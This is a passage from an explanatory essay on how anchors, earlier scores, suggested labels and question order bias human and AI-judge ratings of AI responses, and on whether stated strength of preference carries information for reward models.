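Since $v'$ is always on the same side of $B$ as $v$, the pull never changes the answer to the first yes/no question, but it can change the answers to later ones. In the Stonehenge survey, the first price was £5, and the second was £10 after a yes or £1 after a no. If $\gamma$ is a quarter, a person who would truly pay £11 now has a value of £9.50 and refuses £10, while someone who would truly pay nothing has a value of £1.25 and accepts £1. Follow-up questions therefore make people's values look more alike than they are, with too many of them near the opening price.

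This model can't explain why single yes/no questions tend to produce higher values than open ones, as the OECD reports, but a range of acceptable prices might. If people sometimes say yes to any price inside their range, some will accept amounts they would never have named themselves. When the 44 students answered their first yes/no question, 55% of those offered 10 cents to hear the noise again said yes, compared with 73% of those offered 90 cents. That difference is small enough to be chance. Answers that change so little when the price rises ninefold contain little information about what people want.

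Payment cards avoid a single opening price but show many prices at once. Li and colleagues left out experiments that used price lists because each listed price can serve as an anchor. People who see a card that runs to £200 may infer that some people pay that much. Bohm, Lindén and Sonnegård found a related effect in 1997, when they had people name a selling price and used a random draw to set the buyer's offer. People asked for more when the draw could go unrealistically high. Lowering the top of a payment card would probably lower the answers too, but that wouldn't show which card is right.

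Survey designers can't easily correct each person's answers for anchoring, as they might try to do for shift. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 anchored estimates to show that measures of a person's susceptibility are unreliable. It is more practical to vary the opening price at random and estimate its average effect across the whole sample.

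### Why numbers pull, and what happens on a short scale

The experiments on prices used open-ended amounts, so what they imply for a rating from 1 to 5 depends on why anchoring happens. There are four main explanations.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust insufficiently, starting from the anchor and moving away from it only until they reach an answer they find acceptable. If anything from $20 to $40 seems acceptable, someone who starts at $60 stops at $40, and someone who starts at $10 stops at $20. Starting at $100 also leads to $40, which fits the finding that differences between implausible anchors matter little. On a short scale, a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 or a 4 would give it a 4 after seeing a 5 and a 3 after seeing a 1. A rater who is sure of the score would give the same one in both cases. The evidence for this process is mixed. The metastudy's results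 fit adjustment fairly well, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction.

Under selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility, a number brings to mind information that fits it. After considering whether the average car cost 40,000 marks, German participants were quicker to recognize words such as "Mercedes", and after considering 20,000 marks they were quicker to recognize words such as "Golf". A rater who sees a 5 would likewise think of a response's strengths. Because this changes the judgment itself, it should affect rankings and choices as well as ratings. The ranking of annoyances counts against this explanation, the metastudy's results fit it less well, and Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they couldn't replicate one of its key findings.

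According to the scale distortion theory of Frederick and Mochon (2012), an anchor leaves a person's impression alone and changes how large the numbers on the scale seem. After someone has thought about $10, $50 seems like a lot, so they express the same impression with a smaller figure. An earlier rating should therefore affect later ratings on the same scale, but an earlier price should not affect them, and rankings should stay the same. The theory fits the ranking of annoyances very well. However, it also predicts that considering another number on the scale will replace the old distortion with a new one. In one experiment, people compared each of thirteen objects with its own random number and then estimated all thirteen. Each estimate still leaned toward that object's number, although people had answered twelve other questions in between.

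The remaining possibility is that people take the number as information, as the Amsterdam results suggest. A short scale doesn't prevent this. A rater who sees that others gave a response an average of 4 learns something whether the scale has five points or a hundred. Taking that average into account may even be reasonable, but the developer then gets less independent evidence from each rater.

| Explanation | Pull from an earlier score on the same short scale | Pull from an unrelated number | Effect on rankings |
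|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Yes, if the rater is unsure | Little | Little |
| Selective recall | Yes | Only if it brings relevant qualities to mind | Yes |
| Scale distortion | Yes | No | No |
| Taking the number as information | Yes, if it seems relevant | No | Possible |

The evidence on unrelated numbers is thin. Li and colleagues found six studies in which the anchor and the price were on different scales or dimensions, including one that changed a restaurant's name from "Studio 17" to "Studio 97". The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.14, and the interval around it included zero.

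All four explanations allow an earlier score to pull a later one toward it on the same short scale, and rounding to a few categories doesn't remove this effect. Suppose an anchor raises every judgment by a fifth of a step before the rater picks a category. If judgments are spread evenly between the cutoffs, four out of five ratings stay the same and one in five rises a whole step, so the average still rises by a fifth of a step.

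## Do earlier scores and displayed numbers pull ratings of AI responses?

People who rate AI responses may encounter anchors in several places:

- the score they gave the previous response
- the starting position of a slider
- a label that a language model suggests
- worked examples in the guidelines
- their own earlier answer about the same response

When a slider starts in the middle, people who never move it record a number they didn't choose, as some PRISM participants probably did. Others may move it but stop too close to the middle. Randomizing the starting position, as Kaiser and Lepinteur did, would show how large this second effect is.

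Worked examples are harder to judge because they are meant to influence raters. An example of "much better" gives people a shared reference, much as a modulus does in brightness ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies this idea by adding a scored example to an AI judge's prompt to steady its scale. An unusually extreme example could also shift everyone's labels in the same direction, and adding more raters wouldn't correct the shift.

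### Ratings first, comparison second

In HelpSteer2, raters scored both responses just before comparing them. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the preference-strength label and the gap between the two helpfulness ratings.

A person with a settled opinion would produce this pattern, because someone who thinks one response is two points more helpful should also call it better. The same pattern would appear if people who had just entered a 4 and a 2 chose "better" to match, without comparing the responses again. Averaging several people's answers also raises the correlation by removing noise.

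This is still possible even though pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had consistent winners. Raters had no tie option, so they had to choose between equally rated responses on some other basis, but they could still have relied on the ratings when those differed.

Randomizing the order of the questions would help, with half the raters comparing the responses before scoring them. Their strength labels couldn't be affected by ratings they hadn't given yet. If labels for the same pairs followed the rating gaps more closely when the ratings came first, the earlier question must have changed the later answer. Looking only at each group's correlation could miss this effect, because among raters who compared first, the label might pull the ratings just as strongly.

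Research on consumer reviews suggests that the order of the questions would matter. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) cites evidence that answering specific questions first strengthens their correlation with the overall evaluation. The stronger correlation doesn't necessarily make the overall evaluation worse, since scoring correctness first may lead people to read more carefully. To find out which order gives better labels, a developer would need responses with known differences, such as planted errors.

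The order of the responses may matter too. Raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favored what they read last. Helpfulness ratings also favored Response 2 (39.3% to 33.9%), so any bias could have begun before raters compared the two responses. The worked examples don't seem to have caused it, because all three published examples that show a preference favor Response 1. Randomly swapping the two responses would separate their quality from the effect of their position.

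### Pull and contrast

A high score can pull the next score up (assimilation), or a good item can make the next one look worse (contrast). In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), for example, one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones.

Huang, He and colleagues (2018) tried to measure both effects at once in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*. In their first experiment, 25 women rated the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 8. The researchers predicted each rating from the current face's attractiveness, the rating the person had just given, and the previous face's attractiveness according to other people. An extra point in the previous rating raised the next one by 0.21 points, while an extra point in the previous face's attractiveness lowered it by 0.23. Because more attractive faces also got higher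 ratings, the two effects nearly canceled, and checking only whether ratings fell after attractive faces would have shown almost no effect.

These numbers could also arise if people are lenient for a while and then strict for a while, even if no face affects the rating of the next. A previous rating that was high for that face would then be a sign of leniency, so the next rating would tend to be high too. The regression would give the previous rating a positive coefficient and the previous face a negative one. With a coefficient of 0.21 for the rating, this explanation predicts about −0.23 for the face, almost exactly what the researchers found.

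Their later experiments are better evidence that one rating pulls the next. When people learned each item's value after rating it, contrast with the previous item disappeared, but assimilation to the previous rating only weakened. When faces alternated with ringtones, the previous rating still pulled the next one, again without contrast. Drift in strictness alone would have produced both assimilation and contrast. The experiment with faces and ringtones also suggests that a poem's score could pull the score of a medical answer that follows it, although nobody in these experiments rated text.

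In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017), crowd workers scored batches of 100 translations on a slider that started in the middle. Among reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among workers who failed the quality checks. For reliable workers, the effect also weakened over the batch. The 0.03 figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers estimated each translation's quality from the average score of workers who had seen the same order, and any pull those workers shared would have affected that average too.

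A cruder comparison gave a larger effect, with translations scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 when 15 workers' scores were averaged. Averaging would largely cancel individual drift in strictness, but not a pull from the previous translation, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order.

In two yes/no tasks, the effect ran the other way. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, the odds of giving an answer were 16% lower in one task and 43% lower in the other if the worker had just given that answer rather than the opposite one. This could be a contrast effect, or people may have felt that a different answer was due. Someone who has picked Response 1 four times in a row might likewise start to favor Response 2. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random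 order, which turns a shared bias into noise that averages out across workers, but it can't average out if only one person rates each response.

Training and experience may not remove the pull of earlier scores. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, analyzed 146,727 scores that 88 qualified raters gave to essays in a Chinese entrance exam. Raters gave higher scores after a run of high scores, though the effect was weaker among experienced raters. Older laboratory studies had mostly found contrast, with mediocre essays scoring better after poor ones. The exam data can't rule out drift in how lenient raters were, because a rater who was lenient for an afternoon would also give a run of high scores.

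An item's position in a batch can affect its rating even when the previous item's score doesn't. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people were 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch offensive than the first. They think fatigue or boredom is a likely cause. They had earlier found that asking two questions about a tweet on separate screens changed labeling rates by five to seven points.

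*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating items to find those on which people have no stable opinion. But a rater who remembers giving a 4 may give another 4 and look more consistent than they are. The order of the other items can also affect the repeated rating. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* suggests having people rate the same items twice, in the same order or in a different one. If earlier items matter, ratings should change more between the two rounds when the order differs.

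### Labels suggested by a model

People often accept labels that a language model suggests. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers tag quotes from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, including in a version that labeled the suggestions as coming from AI. The share of suggestions that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

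Some of this increase could be an improvement, because a suggestion can point out a theme that people missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language model caught something human annotators had overlooked, an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. But Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The number of quotes tagged with "basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its own tags hadn't changed. A developer who used such labels to evaluate the model that suggested them would greatly overestimate its agreement with people.

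Suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. But in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students without expert training corrected many wrong suggestions.

These experiments used categories, so they didn't test whether a suggested "much better" would pull strength labels in the same way. It probably would, because a suggestion from a capable model looks relevant, and relevant numbers had the strongest effects in the pricing experiments. A simple safeguard from *WhoSaidIt* is to show the model's answer only after the person has recorded their own. The developer can then keep both the independent judgment and any later correction.

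### Prior scores in an AI judge's prompt

An AI judge's prompt can also include an earlier score. If a judge rejects an answer and another model revises it, the old score may remain in the prompt for the next evaluation. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how earlier scores affect eight AI judges. The judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. One prompt contained only the task, answer and scoring rules. A second also called the answer a revision, and a third added an attempt number and a prior score.

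The researchers drew the prior score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the answer, but they didn't tell the judges this. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average with the third prompt than with the first. Relative to the normal spread of scores, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the largest shift, at 0.71 standard deviations, but this was only a quarter of a point. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Newer judges may react differently.

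The number itself may not have caused the drop. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the first prompt, 4.80 with the second and 4.36 with the third, but changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The judge may have treated any failing score as a sign of a weak answer. On one summary, however, an extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The study didn't test prior scores of 4 or above, so it can't show whether high scores pull ratings up.

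Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real marketing messages, which people had sorted into three categories of compliance. An older AI classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did, a relative drop of 48%. For the 219 messages the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without seeing the wrong label, but switched to it on 17 of them (10.18%) when it was shown.

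They then tried two extra instructions, one telling the judge to analyze the answer step by step and the other telling it to ignore prior scores and other information about revisions.

| Extra instruction | Score shift on one summary | Old errors corrected, without and with the wrong label | Accuracy on the other messages, without and with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 21.6%, 11.3% | 76.3%, 68.5% |
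| Analyze step by step | −0.63 | 36.9%, 22.5% | 68.0%, 62.6% |
| Ignore earlier scores | −0.46 | 29.7%, 22.5% | 74.4%, 74.4% |

The warning worked fairly well on the messages, where a wrong label no longer lowered accuracy, but it didn't reduce the shift in scores on the summary. Step-by-step analysis made that shift larger. It helped the judge correct more old errors but lowered accuracy on the other messages, even when no label was present. Removing the old scores from the prompt is more reliable than either instruction.

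A judge's earlier scores are harder to remove when it rates several qualities of an answer at once. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) cites research in which an AI judge's earlier ratings influenced its later ones in such tasks. Scoring each quality in a separate prompt would prevent this but cost more.

### What cancels within a pair

Suppose two responses deserve ratings of 4 and 2, and the rater's judgment shifts a fifth of the way toward any number they have just seen. The table shows the ratings before rounding.

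| What the rater sees | First rating | Second rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier number | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A 5 before each response | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| A 5 before the first response only | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Only their own first rating, before the second response | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

A single rating keeps the full error from an anchor. If the anchor adds the same amount to two ratings, the error cancels when they are compared, but a 5 placed before both responses shrinks the gap between them by a fifth. An anchor that affects only one response doesn't cancel. For example, if an AI judge scores a first draft and a revision separately, and only the revision's prompt includes an old failing score, the revision could lose even if it is better.

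A strength label already measures the gap between two responses, so there is no second label to subtract to cancel an anchor's pull. Suppose Response 2 deserves a 1, for "slightly better", on HelpSteer2's scale from −3 to 3. A suggested 3 would pull the judgment to 1.4, and a suggested −3 would pull it to 0.2, leaving Response 2 barely ahead. Randomly swapping the responses can't correct an anchor that makes every difference look large, such as a run of "much better" labels in which some favor Response 1 and others favor Response 2.

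## Does a stated strength of preference predict anything?

A biased label such as "much better" can still be useful in three ways. It may predict that the winner is more likely to win again when someone repeats the comparison. It may put differences in the right order, so that pairs labeled "much better" differ more than pairs labeled "slightly better". Or the spacing between labels may be meaningful, so that coding them as 1, 2 and 3 gives roughly the right proportions.

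A developer who only wants to give doubtful comparisons less weight needs the strength labels to predict which response is preferred. A developer who wants to weigh one medical error against several typos needs the distances between labels to be meaningful, which is much harder to establish.

### What agreement between raters can show

The HelpSteer2 researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. To calculate it, take two raters' labels for the same pair of responses, square the difference, and average this over all pairs. Then do the same for labels matched at random:

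$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the scale from −3 to 3, labels of 1 and 2 add 1 to the observed disagreement, while labels of −3 and 3 add 36.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels, so the raters disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they required the three closest labels for each task to lie within two points of each other, and to 0.878 after they also removed tasks whose labels averaged to a tie. They credit the removal of outliers with improving agreement, but a filter that discards disagreement will always raise measured agreement.

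Random labels show how large this effect can be. Suppose three raters each roll a die to choose one of the six grades. Their kappa would be 0 before filtering, 0.83 after the first step and 0.86 after the second. Only 28% of these random tasks would pass the first step, compared with 90% of the real ones. But the real tasks had up to five raters, and with five, every random task would pass, because at least three of any five labels must favor the same response and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart.

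The raw figure of 0.489 does rule out pure guessing, but it says little about strength. Because kappa squares the differences, it depends mostly on whether raters pick the same winner. Two raters who always agreed on the winner and chose the strength at random would have a kappa of 0.86. If they agreed on the winner 79% of the time and still chose the strength at random, their kappa would be 0.49, about the same as the real raters'. (These calculations treat −1 and 1 as two points apart. Some software treats them as neighbors, which would lower the 0.86 to 0.77.)

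Unfiltered labels from other datasets seem less reliable. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people judged each pair, and each could call a preference slight or significant or declare a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.268. In 11% of the pairs, one person significantly preferred the first response while another significantly preferred the second. The same happened in 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs when the researchers counted a gap of at least two rating points as a significant preference. A strong label from one person therefore doesn't guarantee that others will agree on which response is better.

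### Asking the same people again

People who disagree with each other may still have stable preferences of their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the participant. They could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

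| First answer | Same winner three days later | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 37, so it could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the answers as independent even though each person gave several. Detecting a 15-point difference reliably would take roughly 150 comparisons at each strength.

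The result is at least in the expected direction. A person who slightly prefers an answer needs only a small change of mind to call the two about the same, and the study counts that as a failure to repeat the choice. The study doesn't report how many people switched to a tie and how many switched to the other answer. It also measures only whether the winner stayed the same, so a "much better" that became "slightly better" counts as a repeated choice.

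The researchers considered the "slightly better" answers too inconsistent and left them out when they trained and tested their reward model. Twenty-nine comparisons seem too few to justify that decision. Even if those answers are noisy, leaving them out removes most of the information about small improvements.

### Predicting another rater's vote

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues, who developed the margin method with a learned scale for each prompt, ran a much larger test of whether strength labels in HelpSteer3 predict another rater's choice. They set aside one rater's label and kept only the cases where the remaining labels all favored the same response. They then averaged the strength of those labels and checked whether the missing rater had picked the same winner. This gave a more impressive result, but the restriction to unanimous cases explains most of it.

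The last column of the table shows what three raters rolling dice would produce after the filter.

| Average strength of the other labels | Votes tested | Same winner | Same winner, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are an artifact of the two-point limit, which Wang and colleagues also applied to HelpSteer3. Under that limit, a label of −1 can remain beside two labels of 1, but not beside a 2 or a 3. All 118 dissenting votes in the test must therefore have appeared beside two "slightly better" labels.

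The weakest and strongest groups differed by 3.65 points (interval 2.98 to 4.32), which met the criteria Khorasani and colleagues had set in advance. Random labels would also have met the main criterion, with a difference of 10 points. The researchers stress that their result applies only when the other raters are unanimous. They also say that it doesn't establish equal spacing or how confident a label should make us, and that it can't distinguish a larger difference between responses from less noise in judging them.

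A proper test would use the labels from before the filter. If one rater's "much better" still predicted another rater's choice more often than "slightly better" did, that would be good evidence that the labels predict direction.

### Using only the order of the labels

Strength labels can also be tested by training on them, since labels that contain information should produce a better reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the labels and ignores their spacing. Within each rater's comparisons, it ranks clear preferences above slight ones, then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' scores when a comparison ranks higher.

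Suppose a rater clearly prefers the winner of one comparison and slightly prefers the winner of another, and the reward model's score gaps are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The method maximizes

$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. It pushes both gaps above zero, so the model learns which response won each comparison as well as which preference was stronger. The loss (the negative logarithm of $P$) is 0.72 if the gap is 2 for the clear preference and 1 for the slight one, and 1.53 if the gaps are swapped. The plain loss would be 0.44 in both cases.

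When there is no other comparison to rank a comparison against, the formula reduces to the plain loss. Nobody has to decide how much extra weight to give a clear preference. The method also never compares one rater's "clear" with another's, so it doesn't matter if some raters stretch the scale more than others.

Kaufmann and colleagues used simulations, where they knew the true values, to check how well the method recovers the size of differences. They correlated the true and learned differences, ignoring direction. With simulated response times as the sign of strength, the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the plain loss. In a noisier simulation, it was 0.56 with response times and 0.50 with the plain loss. Good information about order can therefore help a reward model learn sizes, although a model trained with the plain loss already learns something about them. Nobody can run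 the same check on human preferences, because the true values are unknown.

The test on real labels used MultiPref. For each pair, the researchers randomly picked one of the four raters' choices as the winner, to imitate the usual practice of collecting one judgment. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model 30 times with each source of strength. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, which mainly checks whether a reward model prefers the right response.

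| Source of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| The rater's own label, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Using stated strength scored 0.6 points higher than the plain loss, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41). Training on a random ranking lowered the score by 4.9 points, so the raters' labels must contain enough information to offset the harm of a bad ranking. The comparison with random rankings slightly overstates the labels' value, because a third of the response pairs had no partner with a different strength and received the plain loss instead.

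On MultiPref pairs held back from training, the model with stated strength was right 73.9% of the time and the plain model 70.9%. But a plain model that went through the data twice instead of three times reached 74.2%. The improvement may therefore come from less overfitting.

These results are modest evidence that stated strength contains information, but they don't show what kind. Clear preferences may involve larger differences between responses, or they may only identify comparisons where the recorded winner is more reliable, which would also help a model pick the right response.

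### Response time as a substitute

Developers can record how long a rater takes to choose without asking extra questions. In the usual theory, the drift-diffusion model, a person gradually accumulates evidence until one option is far enough ahead. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Experiments on food choices support this, and some economists have used response times in the same way to study happiness.

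In MultiPref, though, response time did no better than a random order, even when the researchers compared each rater only with themselves and on texts of similar length. The recorded time included reading both responses, judging several separate qualities and explaining the choice. For a typical rater, time correlated at 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with how strongly the four raters agreed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times may be more useful when people only have to make a simple choice. That is plausible, but longer responses will still take longer to read.

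### Does agreement measure strength or obviousness?

Agreement among raters improved the score by 3.0 points, far more than stated strength did. But the agreement score is itself calculated from strength labels, so the experiment compared four people's strength labels with one person's. A clear vote for the majority's choice counts as 1 and a slight vote as 0.5, votes for the other response are subtracted, and the total is divided by four.

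The score also mixes very different situations. Each of these sets of votes gives 0.5:

- four slight preferences for the same response
- two clear preferences for the same response and two ties
- three clear preferences for one response and one clear preference for the other

The exact value of a grade seems to have mattered little. Counting a slight preference as 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5 made only a small difference. Converting the agreement score into a target probability for the plain loss improved on ordinary training by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. Ranking comparisons by the score therefore worked better than using its value.

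The model that used agreement also took about 2.8 times as many judgments to match the plain model's final score. It used about 30% fewer pairs, but four people had judged each one.

A more serious problem is that agreement, like choice frequency, can be higher when responses differ by a typo than when one recommends a dangerous drug dose. Suppose four raters compare two responses that differ only by a spelling mistake, and all slightly prefer the correct one. The agreement score is 0.5. In another pair, one response recommends a dangerous dose but has a nicer layout. Three raters miss the dose and slightly prefer that response, while the fourth notices it and clearly prefers the safe one. The score is 0.125, so the method would rank the preference about spelling as stronger. There is also a 75% chance that the randomly chosen label favors the dangerous response.

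Low agreement can also hide strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. If one person strongly prefers a short answer and another strongly prefers a detailed one, their votes cancel and the pair looks like one that nobody cares about. A developer building a single model for both people may reasonably treat it that way, since neither response would please them both. But the score then measures how well a response suits the group, not how much each person cares.

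Reward models may not even distinguish between pairs of responses on which raters agree and pairs on which they strongly disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

The 3.0-point gain therefore probably reflects reliability at least as much as strength of preference. Agreement helps identify comparisons whose winner most people would accept, which is useful for training a model to pick winners, but it can't replace asking people how much the difference matters.

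### Testing the spacing

None of these results shows that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better", or any other multiple. Researchers could measure the spacing between labels by having people compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If the labels are coded 1, 2 and 3, two "slightly better" steps should add up to one "better". With INF-ORM's coding of 1, 3 and 10, it should take three. Researchers could estimate the best-fitting values across many prompts, but they would have to allow for noise and for the lack of a label above "much better".

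Existing datasets contain almost no data that could test this. Khorasani and colleagues found only one prompt among the 22,756 in HelpSteer3's training data where the comparisons form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. HelpSteer2 has none. Such data would be fairly simple to collect, preferably with different people judging each pair so that nobody adjusts their answers to be consistent. But it would show only how the grades are spaced within a prompt. Even if "better" equaled two "slightly better" steps on every prompt, a step between two poems might still matter far less than a step between two drug doses.

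## Do comparisons resist these biases better than ratings?

We can ask people to compare two improvements, such as a better poem and a safer drug dose, and say which matters more. They don't use a scale, so they can't shift or stretch one. Researchers have only recently tried such questions with language models, but they have tested best–worst scaling, a simpler form of comparison, against ratings for years.

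### Picking the best and the worst

Best–worst scaling uses the best-and-worst choices described earlier, in which two picks from a set of four settle five of the six pairs. Researchers show each item in several sets with different companions and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked best} - \text{times picked worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If people see a response eight times and pick it as best five times and as worst once, it scores 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1.

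Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers either rated how positive a term was from −4 to 4 or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. Each method got about 64,000 judgments. The researchers split each method's judgments at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with three tenths as many judgments. When a worker rated the same term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

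The advantage was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 for comparisons and 0.17 for ratings. These phrases are probably similarly positive, so small inconsistencies in ratings easily change their order.

These figures show that best–worst scaling gives similar scores when researchers repeat it, but not that the scores are right, since nobody knows the true scores. The test also counts a choice among four terms as one judgment, the same as a rating of one term.

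Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) timed best–worst scaling and categorical labeling in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*. Four linguists looked for bias in messages praising coworkers. They took about 25 seconds to categorize a sentence and 60 seconds to judge a set of four. With about two sets per sentence, 107 sentences took 3.5 hours by best–worst scaling, compared with 45 minutes by categories.

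At those speeds, best–worst scaling could still be the faster way to get reliable scores. To reach 0.95, Kiritchenko and Mohammad needed either three best–worst judgments per term, which would take 180 seconds, or ten ratings, which would take 250. But chatbot responses can be long, and if judging a set of four takes four times as long as rating one response, three sets would take as long as twelve ratings, making best–worst scaling slower.

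A best–worst score is also meaningful only relative to the other items. Glenn and colleagues point out that adding items later requires new sets that mix old and new. Rare problems are also hard to measure this way. In a larger collection of 4,224 sentences from the same source, only 452 showed any bias, so most sets drawn at random would contain little or none, and people would still have to pick a most biased sentence. The worst of four good chatbot answers may have no flaw beyond a clumsy sentence, but if people always pick it as the worst, it scores −1, the same score that an answer recommending a lethal overdose would get.

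### Best–worst choices on AI-written text

In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), Tang, Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether AI-written summaries were faithful to news articles. Four models summarized 100 articles from each of two collections. In one format, workers rated every summary. In another, they picked the most and least faithful of each article's four summaries. In a third, they also graded the gap between those two on a three-point scale.

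For each collection, the table shows agreement between people on individual summaries, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also shows the correlation between the models' scores from two separate groups of workers.

| Format | CNN/DailyMail, agreement | CNN/DailyMail, model scores | XSum, agreement | XSum, model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
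| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus a grade | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the four models' average ratings were all between 3.86 and 4.02 out of 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that comparisons helped there because workers couldn't give every summary a 5 and had to look for differences. The models differed more on XSum, and ratings did about as well as comparisons. The correlations between model scores are rough because each covers only four models. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that comparisons are better for telling apart responses of similar quality.

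Adding a grade improved agreement in both collections, so people's judgments of the size of the difference seem to have contained some information. But grading also brings back the problem of stretch.

Cheaper formats can come close to best–worst scaling. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) used repeated rounds of best–worst choices to sort product reviews from most negative to most positive. They found the method effective but too expensive for large tasks, and recommended a simple slider instead. Slider scores correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings, as did ratings on a seven-point scale. In another version, people dragged four reviews up and down a bar to show how far apart they were. This gave noisier results than picking the best and the worst, which suggests that asking for distances can make even the order less reliable.

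Tests with an AI annotator show how much the result depends on the human scores used as the standard. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, had GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, judge the strength of emotions in tweets that people had scored by best–worst scaling. The average correlation with the human scores was 0.78 for GPT-3.5's own best–worst scores, 0.66 for its ratings of four tweets in one prompt, and at best 0.62 for its ratings of single tweets.

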